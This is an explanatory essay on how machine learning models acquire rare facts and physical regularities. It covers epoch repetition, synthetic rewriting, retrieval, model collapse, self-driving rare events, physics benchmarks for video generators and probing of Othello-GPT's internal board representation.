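The simplest way to get more exposures is to train on the same data several times. Each complete pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with different amounts of data and repetition, and found that up to four epochs lowered the loss almost as much as the same quantity of new text. After that, each further pass helped less. Their fitted curve is approximately

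$$\text{effective data} = U\left[1 + 15\left(1 - e^{-R/15}\right)\right]$$

where *U* is the amount of distinct text and *R* is the number of passes after the first.

| Passes over the data | Worth this many passes' worth of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 15.8 |

On this curve, repeating the text any number of times helps no more than having 16 times as much unique text. But the curve describes average loss, and a fact mentioned only once would need 100 passes through the text to get 100 exposures.

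Developers can choose to repeat only the documents they think are most valuable. OpenAI did this with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web crawl. Repeating Wikipedia helps a model learn the facts in it, but makes the model worse at learning facts that appear only elsewhere.

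Heavy repetition can also harm a model. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated 0.1 percent of a dataset 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of the training text. A model with 800 million parameters then performed only as well as one half its size, even though the other nine tenths of the text was not repeated. They suggest that memorising the repeated text used up capacity the model needed for general patterns. Repetition also adds no new information, so it cannot teach a model a fact that nobody recorded.

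### Rewriting a source in many forms

Exposures also differ in quality. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one fixed biography of each invented person until it could reproduce the text. They then taught it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, where it answered only about 10 percent of the questions correctly. When each person instead had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to about 97 percent.

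Both versions contained the same facts, but the model stored them differently. With a single fixed text, it can learn to produce the birth city only after the exact words that preceded it in training. If the order varies, only the person's name reliably predicts the city, so the model learns to connect the two.

Including several versions of some people's biographies in the training data also helped a model recall facts about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li gave one group several biographies each, as celebrities have, and another group only one. Accuracy on the second group rose from about 4 percent to about 87 percent when the first group was in the training data. The model had apparently learned a general way to store facts about people, which it also used for the second group. Such a regularity can help a model learn arbitrary facts, but only if those facts are in the data. The single biographies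 were also repeated many times during training, so the result does not show learning from one exposure.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to real documents in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. They used 265 books and articles totalling about 1.3 million tokens. A language model listed the people, places and ideas in each document, then wrote new passages about how pairs and groups of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original. The researchers continued training Llama 3 8B on these passages, then asked it four-option multiple-choice questions without letting it consult the documents.

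| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 39.5% |
| Further training on the documents themselves | 38.2% |
| Further training on the generated passages | 56.2% |
| Original model, with a search of the documents | 60.4% |
| Generated passages and search together | 62.6% |

Training directly on the documents did not help, while training on the generated passages gave about 80 percent of the improvement that search did. The passages mostly made explicit what the documents already implied. For example, if chapter 2 names a character's employer and chapter 9 gives the employer's location, a passage can state both facts together so that the reader doesn't have to connect them.

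Rewriting takes much more computation than repetition, since another model has to generate hundreds of tokens for each original one. That model can also introduce mistakes or add facts that weren't in the source. An added fact is new to the smaller model, but some earlier model had to learn it from somewhere. Developers must also decide which sources to rewrite. They can rewrite a company's manuals, but rewriting the whole web 350 times would be impractical.

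### Looking facts up

When a system with retrieval receives a question, it searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model can then take the answer from those passages even if it never saw the fact in training, so a document that appears once in the collection can be as useful as one that appears a thousand times.

Mallen and colleagues, who built PopQA, found that giving models a search tool helped most with unpopular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a search tool did better than GPT-3 alone, although GPT-3 has about 65 times as many parameters. Models with tools later scored almost perfectly on *SimpleQA Verified*, which is consistent with this finding.

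Retrieval can make up for facts that appeared too rarely in training, and it can also add facts that weren't in the training data, such as those in newer documents or private archives. It works only if somebody wrote the fact down and the search finds the right page. Mallen and colleagues report that for about 10 percent of questions, GPT-3 answered correctly without the retrieved text but incorrectly with it. Searches for people who share a name with somebody famous are probably especially error-prone.

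A system with a search tool can therefore answer questions about many rare facts, but this isn't evidence that scaling teaches them to the model. Retrieval is less useful for regularities. A page about friction can supply the formula, but the model's ability to apply it correctly and in the right situations depends on its training.

### Training on generated data

Developers can also train new models on text that older ones wrote without a source document. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of repeating this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this degradation model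 collapse and found that it starts with the loss of rare cases.

A simple example shows why. Suppose each generation produces a dataset of a fixed size, and the next model gives every item the frequency it had in that dataset. By chance, some rare items appear less often than they should, and some don't appear at all. An item that is missing from one dataset has a frequency of zero in the next model and never returns. The chances of loss are:

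| Expected appearances in the first dataset | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Real models can lose rare items faster than this, because they may underestimate the probability of rare items, and generation software that discards unlikely tokens removes more of them. They can also assign some probability to things they have never seen, but for arbitrary facts, most of that probability goes to false statements.

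Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not delete the old data. In their experiments, models that trained on the original data together with all the generated data did not collapse. They also proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the previous data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first model. If the data accumulates instead, the *i*th generation adds only about 1/*i*² as much error, and

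$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

The error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first model. Shumailov and colleagues found much less degradation when they kept 10 percent of the original data in each generation.

Keeping the real data prevents a rare fact from disappearing but does not make it easier to learn. If nine tenths of the training text is generated and omits the fact, the fact's share of the data falls to a tenth of what it was. Stanford HAI reports that mixing real and generated data can make training five to ten times faster, but does not make the final model better than one trained on real data. It found no definitive evidence that generated data can fully make up for a lack of real data in pretraining.

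The exceptions are fields in which something outside the model can check the output. A program can generate a new multiplication problem and compute the right answer, and running code shows whether it works. These checks do provide new information, and there is no limit to the number of examples. They work for regularities with a known test, but no program can check an invented birthday without a record of the real one.

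Developers also collect generated text without intending to. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) ran a detector on almost half a million English-language pages from the past five years. In July 2026 it found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of pages, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The detector flagged about 1 percent of .com pages in January 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its false-alarm rate is probably about 1 percent.

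Text from before 2022 is still available, which supports Gerstgrasser and colleagues' assumption for older facts. Human accounts of later events are mixed with generated ones. In January 2026 the detector flagged 9.4 percent of .com pages but only about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages, so developers can reduce the share of generated text by choosing their sources. But using only official and academic sites would exclude many of the blogs and local pages where obscure facts appear.

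### Rare events on the road

With self-driving cars, the rare things are events, such as a child running out from behind a van in heavy rain. Developers need examples of these events to train the software and to find out how safe it is.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving the second of these takes. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car had the same rate, the chance of no fatality in *n* miles would be

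$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-n \times 1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000}$$

A fleet with the same fatality rate as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet would therefore have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as people. Measuring its fatality rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 400 years to cover.

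Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by early 2026. Human drivers average about two fatalities over that distance. Less serious crashes are much more common, so they give earlier evidence about safety, but they may have different causes from fatal ones.

The mileage needed for training is just as discouraging if each type of event needs its own examples. If an event happens once in 100 million miles, collecting 100 examples would take about 10 billion miles of driving. The software may need far fewer examples if it has learned a regularity that covers the event. For instance, a car that can recognise a large object blocking its lane doesn't need to have seen a sofa on a motorway before.

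Developers use simulation to supply the rest, sometimes starting from records of other people's crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon et al., 2021) rebuilt 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's cars had not experienced these crashes, so the police records added information that the fleet's own data lacked. But the company ran the test itself, and the simulation assumed that the other drivers would behave much as they had in the real crash.

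Generative models can produce driving scenes that were never recorded. *SceneDiffuser++*, a 2025 paper by Waymo researchers, describes a model that learns from recorded traffic and generates the movements of cars, pedestrians and traffic lights over a whole trip. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which also generates camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses). Waymo based it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of video, then trained it further on driving data. An engineer can change the weather, move other vehicles or describe a new scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The announcement shows selected scenes and does not measure how much they improve the driving.

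A simulator can produce events missing from the fleet's records, such as an elephant on the road. Elephants are rare on American roads but common in videos, from which Genie 3 learned what they look like and how they walk. The simulator combines that knowledge with Waymo's streets. The information about elephants is new to the driving software, but it originally came from video recordings.

A generator has more difficulty with facts that none of its sources contain. It can show an elephant crossing a street, but not how often this happens, so engineers need accident statistics or another outside source to decide how much weight to give the scene. It may also have little information about how an elephant reacts when a car brakes sharply in front of it. If the generated reaction is wrong, the driving software gets thousands of examples of it.

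Errors in physics would have the same effect. A car braking from 20 metres per second stops in about 29 metres on dry asphalt and about 200 metres on ice, assuming friction coefficients of 0.7 and 0.1. A simulator that showed a realistic icy road but let cars brake as they do on asphalt would teach the software to start braking about 170 metres too late.

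## Do video generators follow physical laws in situations unlike their training data?

A video generator that shows a car stopping too soon on ice may have been trained on too few videos of icy roads. Or it may have learned what braking cars usually look like without learning how friction slows them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers test the generator in conditions that a physical law covers but the training videos did not, such as a ball moving at a new speed, and measure whether the generated motion follows the law.

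### Three simulated motions

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, first posted in 2024, is the most controlled test of the claim that scaling turns video generators into simulators of the world. Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance and two universities trained generators from scratch on simulated two-dimensional videos, so they knew exactly which motions each model's training data contained.

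Each video showed a ball moving horizontally at constant speed, two balls of different sizes colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling in an arc. All the balls had the same density, so their sizes revealed their masses. The model received the first three of 32 frames, which are enough to work out the velocities, and had to generate the rest.

Kang and colleagues trained models with 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos. They located the balls in the generated frames and compared their velocities with the correct ones. For a ball at constant speed, the average error was 0.022, in the simulator's units, for the smallest model with the least data and 0.012 for the largest model with the most data. Even perfect videos had a measured error of 0.010 because the measurement was slightly inaccurate, so scaling had removed most of the avoidable error.

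These tests used new videos with sizes and speeds from the training range. Outside that range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data didn't reliably help. The error of a model with 90 million parameters went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos. An even larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better at constant speed.

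Scaling helped much more with new combinations of familiar objects. In each scene, a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, including a jar, a movable bar and a standing stick, fell and hit one another. The researchers kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing, and people judged which generated videos looked physically wrong.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Parameters | Wrong, familiar combinations | Wrong, new combinations |
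|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 6 million | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

The number of videos and the number of combinations grew together, so the table can't fully separate their effects. But the model trained on six combinations already handled familiar ones well, which supports the researchers' view that the variety of combinations mattered more than the number of videos.

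### Copying the nearest case

To test a model outside its training range, the researchers trained it on videos of balls moving from left to right at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0, then gave it the opening frames of videos with slower balls.

Suppose a ball has a speed of 1.5. No force acts on it along its path, so its position should follow

$$x(t) = x_0 + 1.5\,t$$

and after 4 units of time it should have moved 6 units. A model that copies the nearest training speed, 2.5, would move it 10 units. The trained model made this kind of error. After the opening frames, its slow balls tended to speed up towards the range it had seen in training.

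The researchers also trained a model on the same videos plus their mirror images, in which the balls moved left. Given a slow ball moving right, this model sometimes made it turn round. A velocity change from 1.5 to −2.5 is four times as large as one from 1.5 to 2.5, so the model can't simply have defaulted to the nearest velocity in its training data. A slow ball hardly moves in the three opening frames, so they may have looked similar to those of a ball moving left.

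The models did much better between training cases than beyond them. When the training speeds were 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, balls with speeds in between sped up or slowed down towards one of those ranges. When the gap between the ranges was smaller, most balls kept the right speed. In collisions, errors were small when the two balls' speeds fell within the region surrounded by training pairs, and large outside it.

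Other experiments tested which features a model uses to match a new video to its training examples. When a model trained on red balls and blue squares received the opening frames of a video showing a blue ball, it immediately turned the ball into a blue square. It also turned red squares into red balls, and there were no exceptions in 1,400 tests. Similar comparisons of other pairs of features showed that colour took priority over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape.

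The training data linked two features perfectly, as in Geirhos and colleagues' toy example with stars and moons, so it didn't show what a blue ball does. But every training video showed an object keeping its shape, and a model that had learned this rule would have kept the ball round.

### How much do toy simulations show?

The largest of these models had fewer than half a billion parameters and learned motion only from the simulated clips. In the speed experiment, the training clips contained no slow-moving objects. Commercial generators are trained on videos of people, cars and leaves moving at almost every everyday speed. Most of what users request therefore lies between cases in the training data, where even the small models did fairly well. Training on many kinds of motion might also teach a model that objects generally keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction.

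Real video varies in far more ways than a ball on a plain background. Ten features with ten possible values each, such as speed, size, material and camera angle, already give 10 billion combinations. Kang and colleagues argue that this variety makes video much harder to cover completely than text. A generator that depends on similar cases would therefore keep encountering situations missing from its training data, however large that dataset is.

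Only tests on models trained on a broad range of real video can show which side is right.

### Real footage and realistic looks

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, an early test of this kind. They filmed 66 scenarios, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Filming each scenario twice from three angles gave 396 eight-second videos. A generator received the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip if it accepted a single image, and had to produce the remaining five seconds.

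The score compares generated videos with real ones on where, when and how much movement occurs, and on their pixels. Two real recordings of the same scenario differ slightly, so a score of 100 means that a generated video matches a real one as closely as two real recordings match each other. Google's VideoPoet scored highest, with 29.5, when it received several frames, and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, with 10.0.

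The researchers measured realism by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that can watch video, which of two clips was generated. It was right 55.6 percent of the time for Sora, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and 77.3 percent of the time for VideoPoet. Sora, the most realistic generator, had the lowest physics score. Across all eight models tested, realism and physical accuracy were not significantly correlated, though with so few models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant.

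Sora's score is partly unfair because Sora often cut to another shot, and the measures penalise any change of camera. Other errors were unrelated to camera changes. When a burning match was about to enter a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 made a candle appear and lit it. In early trials, Google's Lumiere turned a red pool table green, the usual colour for pool tables.

The two models that could take either one frame or several as input scored higher with several. VideoPoet rose from 20.3 to 29.5 and Lumiere from 19.0 to 23.0. A single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so a model can get the motion wrong even if it has learned the right law.

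### Two objects under one law

Newer tests try to measure the physics more directly. This is difficult because a generated video has no known scale or frame rate. A ball that seems to fall slowly may be a large ball far away. In September 2026 Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoided the problem by comparing two objects in the same video. If two balls fall from heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in times *t*₁ and *t*₂, then

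$$\frac{h_1}{h_2} = \left(\frac{t_1}{t_2}\right)^2$$

whatever the scale. A ball dropped from twice the height takes 1.41 times as long.

The test has 529 scenes, based on 401 real ones, and covers eight phenomena. For most of them, the researchers calculate a quantity *F* that should be the same for both objects and give the video a score of

$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}$$

For example, two blocks of different mass on identical ramps should reach the bottom together. If one takes 1 second and the other takes 1.5 seconds, the score is 0.8. For projectiles and collisions, the score is the share of scenes in which the correct object travels farther.

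| Generator | Falling | Sliding | Rolling | Pendulum | Collision | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 14B | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Wan2.2 5B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos 2.5 14B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
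| Cosmos 2.5 2B | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a common test of visual quality. A physics score of 0.42 is low. For a single video, the formula above gives that score when one quantity is nearly four times the other. Scores varied widely between scenes, so the averages probably mix nearly correct videos with very bad ones.

The highest scores also call for some caution. In the sliding test, a model can get full marks by giving both blocks the same motion, without having learned that mass makes no difference. In the rolling test, a hollow cylinder should take up to about 15 percent longer than a solid one, but a model that rolled both alike would still score about 0.93. In the collision test, if the generated blocks slid random distances, the right one would go farther about half the time. The low collision scores therefore probably reflect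 a more basic failure, such as not making the ball push the block at all.

In tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, the average score for physical consistency rose with model size, from 0.15 to 0.20 in the Cosmos family and from 0.21 to 0.42 in the Wan family. They nevertheless conclude that a larger network doesn't improve physical consistency. Their conclusion holds better for single phenomena, since the larger Cosmos model was worse at bouncing balls and both larger models were worse at collisions. With only two sizes in each family, and possible differences in design and training data, the results are weak evidence about scaling in either direction.

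Vision-language models, which answer questions about videos but don't generate them, were also tested on whether they could tell if a real or simulated video obeyed the law in question. Gemini 3 Flash was right 66 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55 percent. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was right 54 percent of the time, and one with 32 billion parameters was right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one, but this doesn't show how size affects video generators, which learn a different task.

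### Asking for a different gravity

A simulator should also show what would happen if conditions changed, for instance how a ball would fall on the Moon. In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) described such conditions in prompts and measured whether the generated motion matched them. They tested three older open generators, LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter, on simple drawn scenes. The prompts varied gravity, friction, the bounciness of a ball, the stiffness of a spring, and the frequency and damping of a pendulum. They tracked the object in each video and fitted the relevant physical law to its path. On simulator videos, this method recovered the right values almost exactly.

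In CogVideoX's videos, gravity depended on the random seed, a number that sets the noise from which generation starts. Objects fell at about 11.4 metres per second squared with one seed, whether the prompt specified 5 or 15, and at about 7.1 with another. These average 9.25, close to Earth's 9.8, so averaging over seeds could make the model look accurate for Earth even though neither seed gave the right value. Balls generated by CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter lost almost no speed when they bounced, regardless of the bounciness specified in the prompt. LTX-Video mostly left objects near their starting positions.

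The models partly succeeded, because many of their paths fitted the equation for constant acceleration very closely. They could produce the form of the law, but with a wrong constant. The errors don't match either copying the nearest training case or a tendency to return to Earth's gravity.

The evidence has large gaps. For 10 of the 18 combinations of model and parameter, no video contained motion the researchers could fit, in some cases because the clips were too short. They could estimate how motion responded to the prompt for only five combinations, and only one of those estimates was precise enough to establish that the prompt had almost no effect. The drawn scenes also look very different from the video these generators learned from.

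In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten generators, most of them newer, on simulated scenes of household objects sliding, colliding and toppling. They varied friction, starting speed and gravity, which ranged from 1.62 m/s², as on the Moon, to 24 m/s². To measure the physics in a generated video, they reran the scene in a simulator with different values until the motion matched.

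| Quantity | Error on simulator videos | Lowest error of any generator | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 3.6% | 73.5% | MiniMax-H3 |
| Friction | 1.4% | 68.7% | MiniMax-H3 |
| Starting speed | 1.1% | 53.5% | Cosmos3-Nano |

The researchers kept the most measurable tenth of each model's videos for each type of scene, and counted any they still couldn't measure as a 100 percent error. The error figures therefore include some videos with no usable motion as well as videos with incorrect motion. In one video, MiniMax-H3 was prompted to use the Moon's gravity, but the objects accelerated downward at 11.8 m/s², about seven times the correct rate. Across all ten models, the measured gravity hardly increased when the prompt specified stronger gravity.

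A small change in conditions can change the outcome. In one scene, a slow book leaves a can on the table, while a faster one tips it onto a shelf. The researchers tested models on 51 such pairs and counted a success only if the model got both outcomes right. Wan2.2's 14-billion-parameter model did best, succeeding on 42 percent of the pairs they could judge when given detailed prompts that included the expected outcome. Without that description, no model got more than 12 percent.

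MiniMax-H3 was right in 67 to 70 percent of individual cases near a point where the outcome changes, but it got both cases right in only 19 to 23 percent of pairs. If its successes were independent, it would get both right in about 45 to 49 percent of pairs. It therefore probably often showed the same outcome at both settings.

Common measures of video quality don't capture any of this. A "video" made by repeating the first frame matched the true video better than any model's output on three measures, two of them widely used for image quality. Most of each scene doesn't move, so a model that shows nothing happening gets most pixels right. Even a correct outcome is weak evidence that a model follows physical laws, because in 929 of 2,385 gravity tests the outcome was right although the measured gravity was far off.

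Both studies test whether a model can interpret stated physical values, as well as whether it follows physical laws. Few captions in ordinary training data state the value of gravity or the friction of a table, so a model may learn how things fall on Earth without learning what "1.62 metres per second squared" should look like. The failures show that engineers can't yet use these generators to explore unusual conditions on request. They are weaker evidence about whether the models predict ordinary motion correctly.

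### A lamp in an earthquake

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the results most favourable to generators. To test whether predicting pixels teaches a model the laws of motion or only how motion looks, they fine-tuned six pretrained video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement and had to generate the lamp's. The training objective had no physics term.

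Before this training, no model produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, so their earlier exposure to ordinary video was not enough for this task. Afterwards, the best model, Wan2.2, placed the lamp with an average error of 18.7 millimetres, less than one pixel. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking partway through a video, Wan2.2 changed the swing correctly in 60 of 63 cases.

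They then looked for three effects, each fainter in the training data than the one before. The first is resonance, where the lamp swings most if the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural frequency. The second comes from the rigid rod, which makes the lamp rise at both ends of its swing. The third is that large swings take longer than small ones. For a swing that reaches an angle θ₀, measured in radians, the period is approximately

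$$T(\theta_0) \approx T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

where *T*ₙ is the period of a very small swing. A swing of 60 degrees takes about 7 percent longer than one of 10 degrees. This effect accounted for only 0.74 percent of the lamp's squared displacement in training, and only 1 percent of the training windows contained swings beyond 45 degrees.

All six models reproduced resonance, and five reproduced the rise. Five also reproduced the longer period when first given two seconds of a real swing. The models might have copied the period from those two seconds, so Li and colleagues replaced the real swing with an artificial one whose period didn't depend on its size, and most of the effect remained.

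Given a single starting frame, only Wan2.2 reproduced the effect, in three of four random seeds. HunyuanVideo-1.5 left the lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees, although it swung the lamp correctly when given two seconds of motion. It had learned how the swing continues but couldn't start it from an unfamiliar position. The generators in *Principia* and *PhysResponse* also started from a single frame, so some of their failures may have the same cause.

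Another test resembles the one that Kang and colleagues' small models failed. The training lamps had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and the test included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and a third model, Helios, gave the 0.70-metre lamp a shorter period than any training lamp and the 1.76-metre lamp a longer one every time. A model that copied the nearest case would have given them the periods of the shortest and longest training lamps. Wan2.2's median error in length was at most 6.3 percent.

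This is only slight extrapolation. The period depends on the square root of the length, so the test periods were only about 7 or 8 percent outside the training range. By contrast, the slowest test balls in the earlier study moved at 40 percent of the lowest training speed.

Li and colleagues also trained two small models from scratch on the same lamp videos. On cases like those in training, their error was about half that of Wan2.2. But they went beyond the training range in the right direction in at most 18 of 36 tests, while Wan2.2 did so in all 36. When a scene contained three lamps, the small models merged them into one, because every training video showed a single lamp. The pretrained generators kept all three, and the best of them gave each lamp its own period. Wan2.2 could also animate a lamp in a real photograph so that it swung with roughly the right timing.

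Broad pretraining therefore seems to help a model apply a law to new cases, which weakens any argument that large models will fail because small models trained on toy data do. But Wan2.2 is also far larger than the two small models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of size.

The models did worse with sudden events. The researchers trained a version of Wan2.2 on lamps, double pendulums and blocks that rock on the floor. A rocking block should lose speed each time it hits the floor, but the generated blocks lost only about 31 percent as much speed as they should have. The researchers suggest this is because an impact is brief, whereas a large swing takes longer in every cycle.

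### Does further training repair the errors?

Some developers try to correct the physics of a finished generator in post-training. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, used rewards that software can calculate from the video itself. A second program estimates the object's velocity *v* in each frame. When the forces are constant, the velocity changes by the same amount at every step, so

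$$v_{t+1} - 2v_t + v_{t-1} = 0$$

and training penalises any difference from zero. Velocities of 0, 1 and 2 metres per second satisfy the equation, while 0, 1 and 3 leave a difference of 1.

A model can also satisfy the first reward by making the object disappear, so Le and colleagues added a second reward that compares the appearance of the generated video with that of a simulated one. They trained on five motions, including free fall, throws and sliding on ramps. They report that all five improved, and that the improvements held for heights, speeds and friction outside the training range. In the toy simulations, scaling alone did not produce this kind of generalization.

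However, the equation checks only the form of the motion. A ball falling under the Moon's gravity satisfies it as well as one falling under the Earth's, so only the comparison with simulated videos can push the model towards the right value for gravity. The equation also doesn't apply at the moment of a collision, when the forces change abruptly.

*PhysResponse* tested three generators that other developers had post-trained to improve their motion or geometry, and the gains were uneven. PhysAlign had a lower error in speed than its base model (63 percent compared with 78 percent) but a slightly higher error in gravity. PhysRVG improved on friction, but its error in gravity rose from 95 to 140 percent, objects in its videos barely moved, and it got none of the paired outcomes right.

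Training on examples with known physics worked better. Li and colleagues made 72,000 simulated videos of 20 types of interaction and trained the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 on 16 of the types. They also added a numerical encoder so that the model received the requested values for gravity, friction and speed as numbers as well as words. They trained one version on standard prompts and another on detailed ones.

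| Average error | Before | After, standard prompts | After, detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 94.9% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Friction | 130.3% | 70.6% | 87.6% |
| Starting speed | 85.8% | 45.6% | 67.3% |

On the four types of interaction left out of training, the error in speed fell from 93 percent to between 13 and 16 percent, and the error in gravity fell from 140 percent to between 40 and 69 percent. Both versions with the encoder also did better on real videos of falling and sliding objects. Most of the improvement in gravity probably came from the training videos, because a version trained on them without the encoder already had an error of 71 percent with standard prompts. The versions with the encoder also had additional training, so the rest of the improvement may not come from the encoder either.

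More accurate motion didn't always produce the right events. The version trained on standard prompts improved on every measure of outcomes, but the other version got worse on three of the ten. Neither got more than 15 percent of the paired outcomes right. The four new types of interaction used familiar objects, and their gravity, friction and speed fell within the same ranges as in the training videos. They therefore resemble the new combinations of jars and bars, where more varied data helped, and they don't test what the model would do with gravity stronger or weaker than in those videos.

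## Do models form an internal model of how the world works, or a collection of local rules?

A video generator that makes a ball fall at the wrong rate may have learned nothing about gravity, or it may represent the motion correctly at one stage of its computation and lose that information before it produces the video. Correct output is also ambiguous. A network that correctly continues a game or an orbit may track the whole situation, or it may combine many local rules that work on the cases tested. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers examine the network's internal activity or design tests in which local rules would fail.

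### Reading a network's activity and changing it

To train a probe, researchers record the activity of one layer on many examples, each labelled with the information they are looking for, such as whether a ball is moving left or right. If the probe can predict the labels of new examples from the activity alone, the layer contains that information.

Finding information in a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs may also represent the colour of the sofa, and a probe could read the colour even if it has no effect on the answer. The probe may also compute the information itself. The moves of a chess game determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from a network that had only copied the moves. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and try them on an untrained network for comparison.

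To test whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers alter the network's activity until the probe gives a different reading, then let the network finish its computation. If the output changes as expected, the network uses what they altered. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may rely on a second copy of the same information.

### A board learned from lists of moves

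*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both methods on Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model received only lists of moves, such as E3 or F4, and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that the squares formed a grid.

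After the model was trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. The researchers then chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent, so memorised games can't explain the result.

Probes were trained to classify each square as empty, black or white. The linear probes computed a weighted sum of the model's activity, while the nonlinear ones were small neural networks. The table shows the share of squares that the best probe of each kind got wrong.

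| Othello-GPT's training | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, so it could not have computed the board from the moves on its own. The linear probe failed because its labels were based on the discs' colors. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Whether the disc is black also depends on whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine the two pieces of information in the required way. A linear probe works when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that such a probe works even on a model with one layer.

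For the intervention, Li and colleagues changed the activity in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for one square switched to a different state. They repeated this in each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the original board. They then counted how many legal moves on the altered board the model missed and how many illegal moves it predicted. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 of these errors, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

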